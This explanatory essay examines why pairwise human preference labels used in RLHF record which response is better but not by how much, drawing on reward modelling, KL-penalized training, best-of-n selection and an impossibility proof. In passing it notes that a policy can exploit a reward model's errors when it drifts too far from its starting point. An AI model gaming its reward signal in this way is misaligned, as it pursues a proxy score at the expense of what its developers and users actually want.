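# Why pairwise preference comparisons cannot show how much better one response is than another

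## What a comparison label records and what it leaves out

AI developers often train language models on many thousands of human comparisons. For each comparison, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The pick records which answer the person preferred, but not by how much. The better answer may have been slightly clearer, or it may have kept someone from taking the wrong medicine. Knowing which answer is better is often enough for a developer, but some decisions depend on how much better it is.

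A language model receives a text, the prompt, and produces a second text, the response. The prompt can be a single question or a whole conversation so far. Because the model's words are generated partly at random, one prompt can lead to many responses. Researchers therefore treat the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. After its first training, on very large amounts of text, a model only continues the text it receives. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, shows one such model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gives the name, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model with further training gives the name and the dates in office, then stops. Developers call this further training post-training, and they use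 human comparisons in it.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard way to use comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into three parts: collecting human preferences, training a reward model on them, and optimizing the policy against that reward model. Lambert divides it slightly differently, including an earlier stage in which the model imitates human-written answers.

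One of Lambert's example prompts asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One response recounts how the Apollo program culminated in a lunar landing. The other says that people built a special rocket, walked around on the moon and came home safely. If the annotator, who judges the responses, picks the second, the dataset gains one *comparison label*. A comparison label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred, but not by how much.

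The next step is to fit a *reward model*, a function r(x, y) that scores response y to prompt x. Nobody gives this model any scores to copy. The developer instead assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If y⁺ is the response that the annotator preferred and y⁻ the other one, the assumption is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

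Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training then looks for the rewards that make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

$$L = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

A label adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the preferred response two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below, so fitting the model raises the rewards of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward on a prompt doesn't change it. When researchers write the same formula with a person's actual utilities in place of fitted rewards, they multiply the difference by a factor β, called the *choice consistency*.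 Choices are less random when β is higher.

In the last step the developer trains the policy π to produce responses that score well, while holding it near the policy it started from, π₀:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The KL term measures how far the new policy has moved. For responses that the new policy produces, it averages the logarithm of their probability under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The weight λ is the *KL penalty*, and developers need it because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, which a policy can exploit if it drifts too far. (Notation varies. Lambert writes this weight as β, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write it as 1/β.)

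Many developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparison labels without a separate reward model. DPO uses the loss above but replaces each response's reward with λ times the logarithm of the new policy's probability for that response divided by the old policy's.

A comparison label records only which response was preferred, but policy training depends on the sizes of the rewards. The training objective averages rewards over prompts, so a gain of three points on one prompt outweighs a gain of one point on each of two others. The reward sizes come from the Bradley–Terry assumption, which converts how often people choose one response over another into a difference in reward, and from whatever the reward model generalizes from other pairs.

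### Order and size

A person's utilities for three responses to the same prompt, meaning the numbers that express how good she thinks each one is, could be either of the following.

| Response | Utility, first case | Utility, second case |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 |
| Best | 2 | 100 |

If the rater chooses without error, both cases produce the same three labels: best over middle, middle over worst, and best over worst. A developer who sees only these labels cannot tell which case produced them.

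The columns share *ordinal information*, which concerns only order. Any transformation that keeps the order, such as replacing 2 with 100, leaves it unchanged. The columns differ in *cardinal information*, which concerns the relative size of differences. In the first column, the step from middle to best is as large as the step from worst to middle, and in the second it is 99 times as large. Only shifting all the values, multiplying them by a positive number, or doing both preserves cardinal information. For example, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the numbers, but a rise twice as large as another stays twice as large. Turning 0, 1, 2 into 0, 1, 100 changes the relative size of the steps, so no shift and rescaling can do it.

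This may be harmless within a single prompt, since the best response is best in both columns. It becomes a problem when a developer has to give up something on one prompt to gain something on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with illustrative numbers, in which model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one of three prompts and model B has better style on the other two.

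| Prompt | Better model | Label | Difference in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A, by fixing a dangerous error | A wins | 100 |
| Second prompt | B, by better style | B wins | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | B, by better style | B wins | 0.2 |

B wins two of the three prompts, but A's total utility is higher by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6. B would need 500 style improvements of this size to make up for its one medical error, so it could win 499 prompts out of 500 and still be the worse model. Whitfill and Slocum point out that fixing a critical safety flaw and polishing some wording each go into the data as a single "win". They also prove that no method restricted to such data can always find the model a person prefers.

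The example also uses the utilities of only one party, the developer, so the problem would remain even if every annotator held identical views.

The example combines two separate things that a label omits, and a developer can have one without the other.

*Strength of preference* is how much better one response is than another, as a difference in utility. A comparison label does not record it. In the medical example, a third response might correct the error and also read a little more smoothly. If the dangerous answer has utility 0, the plain correction 100 and the polished correction 100.2, an annotator who prefers the plain correction to the dangerous answer produces a label of exactly the same form as one who prefers the polished correction to the plain one, although the second gap is one five-hundredth the size of the first.

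The *importance of a case* is how much differences between responses on one prompt count relative to differences on other prompts. Suppose the annotators did record strength, but separately for each prompt, on a scale from 0 for the worst response they saw to 1 for the best. With only two responses per prompt, the better one scores 1 and the other 0 on all three prompts, so B again leads by two to one. The wrong model still wins because nobody has recorded that going from 0 to 1 is worth 100 on the medical prompt and only 0.2 on each of the others. A single scale common to all prompts, like the last column of the table, supplies both strength and importance. A rule that medical errors outrank style supplies some information about importance without anyone having to measure strength.

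### Why developers collect comparisons at all

The researchers who established the current method considered asking people for scores, which might seem the obvious way to fill these gaps, but had reasons for deciding against it.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and either chose the one with better behaviour, called them equally good, or said she could not compare them. The researchers recorded a preference as 1 for the chosen clip and 0 for the other, recorded a tie as 0.5 for each, and discarded pairs that people could not compare. They fitted a reward function to these answers with the Bradley–Terry model and trained the agent on it. With 700 human answers per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement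 learning on the true reward in the simulated robotics tasks. It also taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 answers in under an hour, although it is unclear how to write a reward function for a backflip.

They asked for comparisons mainly because they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". This was their experience of gathering the data, and later writers have mostly agreed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes comparison as often easier and more reliable than absolute scoring. Whitfill and Slocum, who argue for collecting magnitudes, accept that earlier researchers avoided them because they feared noise, poor calibration and the mental load on annotators.

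Christiano and colleagues also tested whether scores would help if they were free of human error. They replaced the person with a program that reported the exact total reward of each clip, and fitted the reward function to those totals. On the robotics tasks this worked much worse than fitting to comparisons, probably because the scale of the rewards varied a great deal and made the totals hard to predict. On the Atari games, where they had clipped rewards so that in effect only the sign remained, neither format was consistently better. The early case for comparisons was therefore statistical as well as human, since cardinal data can be harder to learn from even when they are perfectly accurate. This finding concerns one fitting method in 2017 and does not show that magnitudes are useless. The researchers also note that clipping would not have suited the robotics tasks, because the relative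 magnitude of the reward matters for learning in those tasks.

A more general attraction of comparisons is that people can often recognize a good answer they could not have written. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a core intuition for why preference data work so well. It is a good reason to ask people for judgements instead of demonstrations, but it is less relevant to whether those judgements should include how much better one answer is.

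Some annotators do indicate how strongly they prefer a response. Lambert describes scales with five or eight points, which run from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work on the Claude models, then reduced the answers to a binary signal to train the reward model. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone does the same: they store the ratings separately and train on pairs labelled only "chosen" and "rejected", which leave out the strength the annotator expressed.

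### How far developers still rely on comparisons

Since 2024, post-training has used other sources of reward alongside comparisons. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) briefly defines the two main ones. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the response, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution. With rubrics, a language model judges the response against each of a list of explicit criteria for a good response, and the developer combines the verdicts into one number.

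Lambert says developers now use far more computation at every stage of post-training and devote a growing share of it to verifiable rewards. Human preferences "haven't gone away", but they change more slowly and get less of the industry's attention. They are still used where no right answer exists, such as in judging which of two poems is better. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but need human or other supervision and can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check.

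Published training reports are consistent with this. For the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA made verifiable rewards the primary stage of reinforcement learning, then ran RLHF as a separate stage to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a teacher model for chat that NVIDIA trained primarily with RLHF, on a mixture that included newly collected preference data.

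The reward models in these systems differ from the one in the formula above. NVIDIA uses *generative* reward models, language models that write out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before giving a verdict. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that these generalize better than traditional Bradley–Terry models. Its reward model is trained on a helpfulness score for each response as well as the ranking, so it learns from more than comparison labels. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also gives both scores and a ranking, and NVIDIA uses it to compare every pair of responses that the policy generates for a prompt. For the October model, NVIDIA compares each response with one fixed response from another company's model and averages the scores over several rubrics.

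For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped conventional scalar reward models. It checked easily verified tasks with rules or test cases. For the rest, it used rubrics and what it calls a minimal set of human annotations, and it used the policy itself as the judge.

Rubrics and verifiable rewards do not remove the question of magnitude. Rubrics are often themselves derived from comparison labels. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge by them, and rewards both for predicting which response a person preferred. A rubric that leads to the right prediction every time earns the full reward, whether or not it gives a medical error more weight than a clumsy sentence. *C2* (2026) also derives its rubrics from binary preferences alone. As for verifiable rewards, *A Cheap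 Verifier is Good Enough* points out that being able to check an answer does not settle what to reward or by how much. For example, a program that gives one point for each correct result gives the same point for a textbook exercise and for a drug dose.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much comparison data goes into the most widely used models. Lambert reports that much of what is still called human feedback now comes from AI systems, and that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The balance makes little difference to the limits described above, because an AI judge that only picks the better response produces the same kind of label.

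## Deciding whether order is enough

Comparison labels alone may be enough for a developer, depending on the decision she wants to make, and she can check before collecting new data. She assigns the responses utilities that fit the labels, then changes those utilities while preserving the order of responses to each prompt. She can change them differently for each prompt, because each label compares only responses to the same prompt. If any such change alters her decision, the labels cannot support it, because they fit both sets of utilities equally well. If no such change alters her decision, knowing the order is enough.

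Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general version of this test. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce in unlimited quantity, and g(R) the decision that someone would base on R. The data are sufficient for the decision if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

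Any two reward functions that would produce the same data must also lead to the same decision. The developer doesn't have to find the true reward function, because a wrong one is harmless if it leads to the same decision.

The stretching test assumes that labels record only the order of responses. How often people choose one response over another can also show how much better it is, but only under assumptions about how people make mistakes.

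### Picking the best response

The simplest case where order is enough is picking the best of several responses to one prompt. The top response stays the same however much the developer changes the gaps between the utilities, as long as their order is preserved.

Best-of-n selection depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses. The developer draws n responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and shows the user the one with the highest score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for this purpose.

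The gain from best-of-n doesn't depend on reward sizes either, if it is measured by how often the selected response beats a single response from the same policy. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives this probability as n/(n+1). The single response comes from the same distribution as the n candidates, so, ties aside, each of the n+1 responses is equally likely to be the best, and the single response beats all n candidates with probability 1/(n+1). Selection from 4 responses therefore wins 80% of the time, and selection from 16 wins 94%. The KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n−1)/n, which also depends only on n. No policy with the same KL divergence from the original can improve on these win rates by as much as one percentage point.

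Choosing how many responses to generate requires knowing how much better the winning responses are. Going from 4 responses to 16 takes four times as much generation, and the extra wins may not be worth that if the winning responses are only slightly better.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only needs to put prompt–response pairs in the same order as the true reward. They compare it to a classifier, which can be useful because it picks the right category even when its probabilities are badly off. They argue that the Bradley–Terry model is not necessary for getting the order right, and suggest training an ordinary classifier to predict whether each response won or lost its comparison. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs.

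The claim that order is enough has been made for optimization by sampling, which includes best-of-n, and for contextual bandits, problems in which a system picks one action for each situation. The claim is right for choosing a single best option. It doesn't extend to a training objective that averages rewards, because the average can change even when the order stays the same.

### What win rate measures

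A developer usually wants to evaluate a whole model, not a single response. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which evaluations comparison data can justify without further assumptions. They start from two requirements. If there is only one prompt, one response and one rival response, the evaluation must rise with the probability that people prefer the response to its rival. When there are many, each prompt, response and rival response must count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that the only evaluations meeting both requirements have the form

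$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,y_0}\big[\,h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\,\big],$$

where y comes from the model under evaluation, y₀ comes from a fixed rival model, and h is any increasing function. If h leaves probabilities unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

Win rate is the right measure for a developer who wants to know which of two models people will choose more often. It passes the stretching test when people choose without error, because stretching utilities then changes none of their choices. But the second requirement weights each prompt by its frequency rather than its importance. Zhang and Ranganath's proof therefore shows what comparisons can support, which may not include everything the developer cares about.

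The choice of h also remains open. Suppose one change to a model raises its chance of winning on some prompt from 50% to 60%, and another raises it from 89% to 99% on a different prompt. The ordinary win rate counts the two changes equally. If h is the log-odds, the second counts about six times as much as the first. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the log-odds version equals the average reward up to a constant, so a developer who maximizes average reward is using log-odds, whether or not she knows it. Zhang and Ranganath show that under Bradley–Terry every version has the same best policy, so the choice of h matters only when a developer can't reach that policy and has to choose between policies that fall short of it.

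### Trade-offs, gambles and costs

As in the medical example, order stops being enough when a gain on one prompt comes with a loss on another. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility proof is in effect a stretching test. Two models differ on only two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two possible developers agree about which response is better on every prompt, so their labels are identical, but they give the prompts different weight and therefore prefer different models. Any algorithm that works from the labels must return the same model to both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them. Collecting more labels would not help, because the new labels would be identical too.

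Ranking responses across prompts, as Sun and colleagues require, would not show which model has the higher total utility. Suppose model A's response to one prompt has utility 10 and model B's has 0, while on each of two other prompts A's response has utility 4 and B's has 6. A's total is 18 and B's is 12. If each 4 were 1 and each 6 were 9, the ranking of the responses would be the same, but A's total would be 12 and B's would be 18.

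Gambles cause the same difficulty within a single prompt. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) describe an AI system choosing between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. Suppose the good outcome has utility 2, the mediocre one has utility 1, and the risky action ends in catastrophe 1% of the time. If the catastrophe has utility 0, the risky action is worth 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 on average and is the better choice. If the catastrophe has utility −1,000, the risky action is worth about −8 on average and is the worse choice, even though the order of the three outcomes is the same. The two actions are equally good when the catastrophe has utility −98, which makes the drop from mediocre to catastrophe 99 times the step from mediocre to good.

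Every policy that generates its responses partly at random is such a gamble. Labels that are enough to pick the best of three responses may not show which of two policies is better for the same prompt, if one of them usually writes a better answer but occasionally writes a dangerous one. Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern in sequential reinforcement learning tasks. Most of the kinds of data they study are enough to find the best policy if the environment stays the same, but error-free comparisons are not, because they reveal only order, which is not enough when outcomes are partly random. Kaufmann and colleagues agree that the best policy depends only on order when outcomes are certain, but they argue that knowing the strength of preferences still helps a reward model generalize.

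Deciding whether an improvement is worth its cost requires even more than the relative sizes of differences in utility. Suppose an improvement is worth 0.6 and costs 1, so it isn't worth buying. Doubling every utility leaves the relative sizes of all differences unchanged, but the improvement is now worth 1.2, more than it costs. A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger model, or for a doctor to review medical answers, has to express the improvement and its cost in the same unit, such as money.

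### Why reward sizes matter in KL-penalized training

Standard policy training fails the stretching test even with a single prompt, two responses and no gamble over outcomes. This follows from the formula for the policy that the training aims at. For one prompt, the KL-penalized objective introduced earlier is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \lambda \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Define a new policy that multiplies each starting probability by the exponential of the reward divided by λ, then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one:

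$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

$$\lambda \log Z \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) call this a well-known result in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*.

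For any two responses, the optimum multiplies their starting odds by e^{gap/λ}, where the gap is the difference in their rewards. If the two start at 50% each and λ is 1, a gap of 0.2 takes the better response to 55%, and a gap of 5 takes it to 99.3%, though both gaps rank the responses in the same order. The overall scale of the rewards matters little, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten, and developers tune λ anyway. But tuning λ cannot correct errors in the relative sizes of the gaps.

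A reward model might learn a gap of 2 between the safe and dangerous answers to a medical prompt, where the true gap is 5, and also a gap of 2 between two answers to a style prompt, where the true gap is 0.2.

| Prompt | True gap | Better response, trained on true gaps | Better response, trained on a gap of 2 for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 5 | 99.3% | 88.1% |
| Style | 0.2 | 55.0% | 88.1% |

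The KL divergence from the starting policy, summed over the two prompts, is about 0.66 for both policies, so they have moved equally far. The reward model with equal gaps ranked both pairs correctly, but half of the movement it produced was on style. The policy trained on it gives the dangerous medical answer 11.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the other policy.

Wang and colleagues deliberately use this sensitivity. They replace each reward r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of a reference response that is already good. This keeps the order of responses to a prompt but flattens differences above the reference. In their example, people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With λ at 1, training on the original rewards multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10, while training on the transformed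 rewards multiplies them by about 1.01. When Wang and colleagues trained a model for helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed rewards gave higher win rates at the same KL divergence, with other language models as judges. They reason that a person would see little difference between two responses that both beat a good reference so reliably. That is plausible for style, but less so if the remaining 1% of cases involve a dangerous error, and we can't tell from the ranking alone which applies.

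Reward sizes also affect how fast a policy learns. Razin and colleagues study policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy in small steps toward responses with higher reward. If the responses the policy is likely to produce get nearly equal rewards, the variance of those rewards is low and the steps become tiny. They prove a lower bound on training time that scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold.

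Their experiment comes close to a stretching test on a real language model. They used an existing reward model as the true reward, then made a second version by shrinking the gaps between its scores without changing any ranking. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs correctly on the policy's own outputs. After putting all the rewards on the same overall scale, they used each to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. The version with smaller gaps ranked every pair correctly, yet training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models did.

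The true rewards aren't always the best ones for training, however. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned reward models worked better than the true reward because it separated responses more widely. With longer training, a policy trained on a less accurate model exploits the model's errors, so its true reward levels off sooner and can even fall. The experiment shows that a correct ranking doesn't determine how training will go, so Sun and colleagues' claim doesn't extend to policy training.

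### Could a flexible model avoid the trade-off?

One objection is that trade-offs between prompts need not arise. A language model conditions on the prompt, so a flexible enough model could give the best response to every prompt. It would never have to give up a medical correction on one prompt for better style on another, and the developer would need only the ranking of responses to each prompt.

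Theorists often assume this much flexibility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) explicitly assumes that the policy can take the optimal distribution over responses for each prompt, whatever it does on other prompts. The paper calls this assumption common in the literature and cites the derivation of DPO as an example. With this assumption and no KL penalty, the objection is correct, because each prompt becomes a separate problem of picking the best response, which passes the stretching test.

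The KL penalty brings back the trade-off, however flexible the model is. The policies in the table above were completely flexible, since each prompt had its own distribution, and equal gaps still led to the wrong result. As Whitfill and Slocum note, penalizing KL divergence is equivalent to limiting how far the policy may move from its starting point. When that limit applies to the average over prompts, moving further on style leaves less room to move on medicine. A developer could avoid the trade-off by reducing λ toward zero, but would then lose the protection that the penalty provides.

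Real models are also not completely flexible. The same weights produce the responses to all prompts, so an update that improves one response can worsen another. Whitfill and Slocum looked for this by tracking the loss on each of 100 validation prompts during a DPO run. The average loss fell as usual, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start.

At the start of DPO training, the new policy is identical to the old one, so the reward difference for every pair is zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. A pair's loss can exceed 0.69 only if its reward difference has become negative, meaning that the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have fallen. The higher loss on about a quarter of the prompts therefore means that training shifted the policy toward the response labeled as worse. This is evidence against the assumption that training improves the policy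 on every prompt, so it can matter which prompts get worse.

Whitfill and Slocum go further and describe the result as clear evidence that training makes arbitrary trade-offs, but the figure is weaker evidence for that claim. These were validation prompts, which a developer holds out of training, so some of the losses may have risen because the model generalized badly, not because gains elsewhere required it. Some labels may also be unreliable, since Whitfill and Slocum's own annotators agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set used to compare them. The loss doesn't measure utility, so the 27 prompts could be trivial or critical. With 100 prompts from one run, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18% to 36% for the share that got worse. A more direct test would be to retrain the model with extra weight on the kinds of prompts that got worse, then check whether the others suffered.

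## What comparisons can and cannot determine

When training improves responses to some prompts and worsens responses to others, a developer needs to know whether the gains outweigh the losses. If her comparison labels don't show this, she might collect more. That works if she has too few labels, but not if comparisons are the wrong kind of data for this question.

Weighing two boxes together a thousand times gives an excellent estimate of their total weight, but does not show how much each box weighs. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine its value. In this example, only the total weight is identified.

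*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that even with a dataset that compares every possible pair infinitely many times, a reward function that fits the labels perfectly can have different best policies from the true reward function.

### Two developers with the same labels

The impossibility proof by Whitfill and Slocum, outlined earlier, is short enough to give in full, with numbers added.

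Ana and Ben are developers who care about two prompts. Each prompt has a better and a worse response, and Ana and Ben agree which is which. Scoring each prompt separately, both would give the worse response 0 and the better one 1. But Ana weights differences on prompt 1 three times as heavily as those on prompt 2, and Ben does the opposite. Only two models are available. Model 1 gives the better response to prompt 1 and the worse response to prompt 2, and Model 2 does the reverse.

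| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the better response to prompt 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Value of the better response to prompt 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total for Model 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total for Model 2 | 1 | 3 |

The proof then goes as follows.

1. Suppose some algorithm always finds the model that a person most prefers, using only her comparison labels and the list of available models.
2. Ana labels both prompts, and so does Ben. Each of them picks the better response every time, so the two datasets are identical.
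3. The algorithm receives the same labels and the same list of models in both cases, so it returns the same model.
4. If it returns Model 1, Ben gets a total of 1 when he could have had 3. If it returns Model 2, the same happens to Ana.
5. The algorithm therefore fails one of them, which contradicts the supposition.

The argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, so it applies to DPO, to a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, and to any future method that takes the same pairwise comparisons as input.

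Collecting more labels or adding more responses would not distinguish Ana from Ben. Suppose each prompt had ten responses, with scores from 0.1 to 1 on the prompt's own scale. Ana and Ben could then label all 45 pairs on each prompt, giving a full ranking. Multiplying every score on a prompt by three does not change its ranking, so Ana and Ben would still agree on all 90 labels.

An algorithm could also hedge by returning a model that behaves like Model 1 with probability p and like Model 2 otherwise. Ana's total would then be 1 + 2p and Ben's 3 − 2p. Whatever p is, their shortfalls from the best possible total of 3 add up to 2. An even mixture leaves each of them one point short, and any other mixture leaves one of them more than one point short.

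Justifying the choice of one model over the other requires information that the labels don't contain. If the algorithm's input also specified that prompt 1 was about drug doses and that its user put medical accuracy first, that information could support choosing Model 1.

### The utilities behind a choice between models

Ana and Ben differ in how they would choose between whole models, so Whitfill and Slocum take such choices as their starting point. They assume that a developer's preferences over models meet four conditions, which are standard in economics:

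- Given any two models, she prefers one of them or is indifferent (completeness).
- If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C (transitivity).
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B (continuity).
- If she prefers A to B, she still does after someone mixes both with the same share of a third model (independence).

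They prove that preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a function r(x, y) such that she always prefers the model with the higher value of

$$U(\pi) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Each response to each prompt has a value r, and a model's total is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the probability that the model gives that response. The sum has no separate term for how often users send a prompt, so r has to include that frequency along with everything else that makes a prompt matter.

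The proof uses a result from the theory of decisions under uncertainty, in which a person chooses an act without knowing the state of the world. Whitfill and Slocum treat each prompt as a state, each response as an outcome and each model as an act, since a model assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Economists often also assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Whitfill and Slocum do not make this assumption, because it would give a response the same value for every prompt.

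Their formula has the same form as the reward term in standard policy training. A developer who meets the four conditions therefore has good reason to maximize a sum of rewards, provided they are the right rewards. A second theorem states how much freedom she has in choosing them. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ represent the same preferences over models exactly when

$$r_1(x,y) = a\,r_2(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

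The shift b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting how models compare. Each model's probabilities on a prompt add up to one, so b(x) adds the same amount to every model's total. But the scale a has to be the same for all prompts.

The medical example from earlier shows the difference. The second column of numbers below multiplies every reward by 10, then adds 5 on the medical prompt and subtracts 3 on the style prompt. The third column divides only the medical rewards by 1,000.

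| Response | Original reward | Common scale, separate shifts | Medical rewards shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical prompt, dangerous | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Medical prompt, correct | 100 | 1,005 | 0.1 |
| Style prompt, clumsy | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Style prompt, smooth | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Medical gain divided by style gain | 500 | 500 | 0.5 |

All three sets of rewards fit the same comparison labels. The first two also lead to the same choices between models, because a medical correction is worth 500 style improvements in both. In the third, a medical correction is worth half a style improvement.

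Comparison labels stay the same under any increasing transformation of the scores on a prompt, even a different one for each prompt, but preferences over models stay the same only if all scores are multiplied by the same positive number and each prompt's scores are shifted by their own constant. The labels therefore don't determine the strength of preference on each prompt, meaning how far apart its responses are in score, or how important each prompt is relative to the others. Even if this spacing were known for every prompt, a set of 1,000 prompts would leave 999 ratios of importance unknown. Other questions can determine the spacing, the importance, or both, and many are as simple to answer as a comparison.

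### Gambles on one prompt

The oldest method uses lotteries, options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Preference labels cannot distinguish utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the worst, middle and best responses from utilities of 0, 1 and 100. A single choice can, if it is between the middle response for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of the best response and a 90% chance of the worst. The middle response has the higher expected utility under the first set (1 against 0.2), and the lottery does under the second (10 against 1).

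Suppose a person chooses between the middle of three responses and a lottery that gives her the best response with probability 0.1 and the worst otherwise. If the responses have utilities 0, 1 and 2, the lottery is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 on average, so she takes the middle response. If the utilities are 0, 1 and 100, the lottery is worth 10, so she takes the lottery. In both cases, her choice shows which option she prefers but not by how much.

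A few more questions can measure the spacing. Set the utility of the worst response at 0 and of the best at 1, and let p be the chance of the best response at which the lottery is exactly as good as the middle response. The lottery is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the middle response also has utility p. In the first case p is 50%, and in the second 1%. If the chance offered in each question is the midpoint of the remaining range, every answer halves that range, and ten answers determine p to within about 0.001.

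John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the general result in the 1940s. If a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy conditions like those listed above, each outcome can be assigned a utility so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. These utilities are unique except that we can add the same constant to all of them or multiply them all by the same positive number. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to reinforcement learning, where a lottery is a distribution over whole sequences of actions.

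Ranking outcomes doesn't show whether a gamble is worth taking, as in the earlier choice between a risky action and a mediocre one. *Models of human preference* gives an example in which comparing the actions does show this. A safe action is worth 0, and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning some amount. The risky action is better if the win is worth 11 and worse if it is worth 9. A person who knows the odds and compares the two actions prefers the risky one in the first case and the safe one in the second.

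For sequential tasks like this, the paper proves that error-free labels always identify the best policies if people judge how good the decisions were instead of how they turned out. The paper suggests that people can do either, and that training or interface design can influence which they do. If so, the same interface can produce labels that identify the best action or labels that don't, depending on what the annotator thinks she is comparing.

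However, lotteries over the responses to one prompt cannot reveal importance. Suppose prompt 1 has a third response halfway between the other two, so that Ana values the three at 0, 1.5 and 3, and Ben values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Both are indifferent between the middle response and an even chance of the best or worst, because multiplying all the utilities on a prompt by three doesn't change choices within it. Whitfill and Slocum's proof covers this case, because it assumes that the two people agree on each prompt about distributions over responses as well as single responses.

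Lottery questions also assume that people take the stated probabilities at face value. In 1957 the philosopher Patrick Suppes and two colleagues tried to measure utilities with gambles for a few cents and needed an event that their subjects would treat as a fifty-fifty chance. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, recount that the subjects seemed to care whether a coin landed heads or tails and whether a die came up odd or even, so the experimenters eventually engraved the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on the faces of a die. The data still did not settle whether people choose according to expected utility.

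### Comparing improvements

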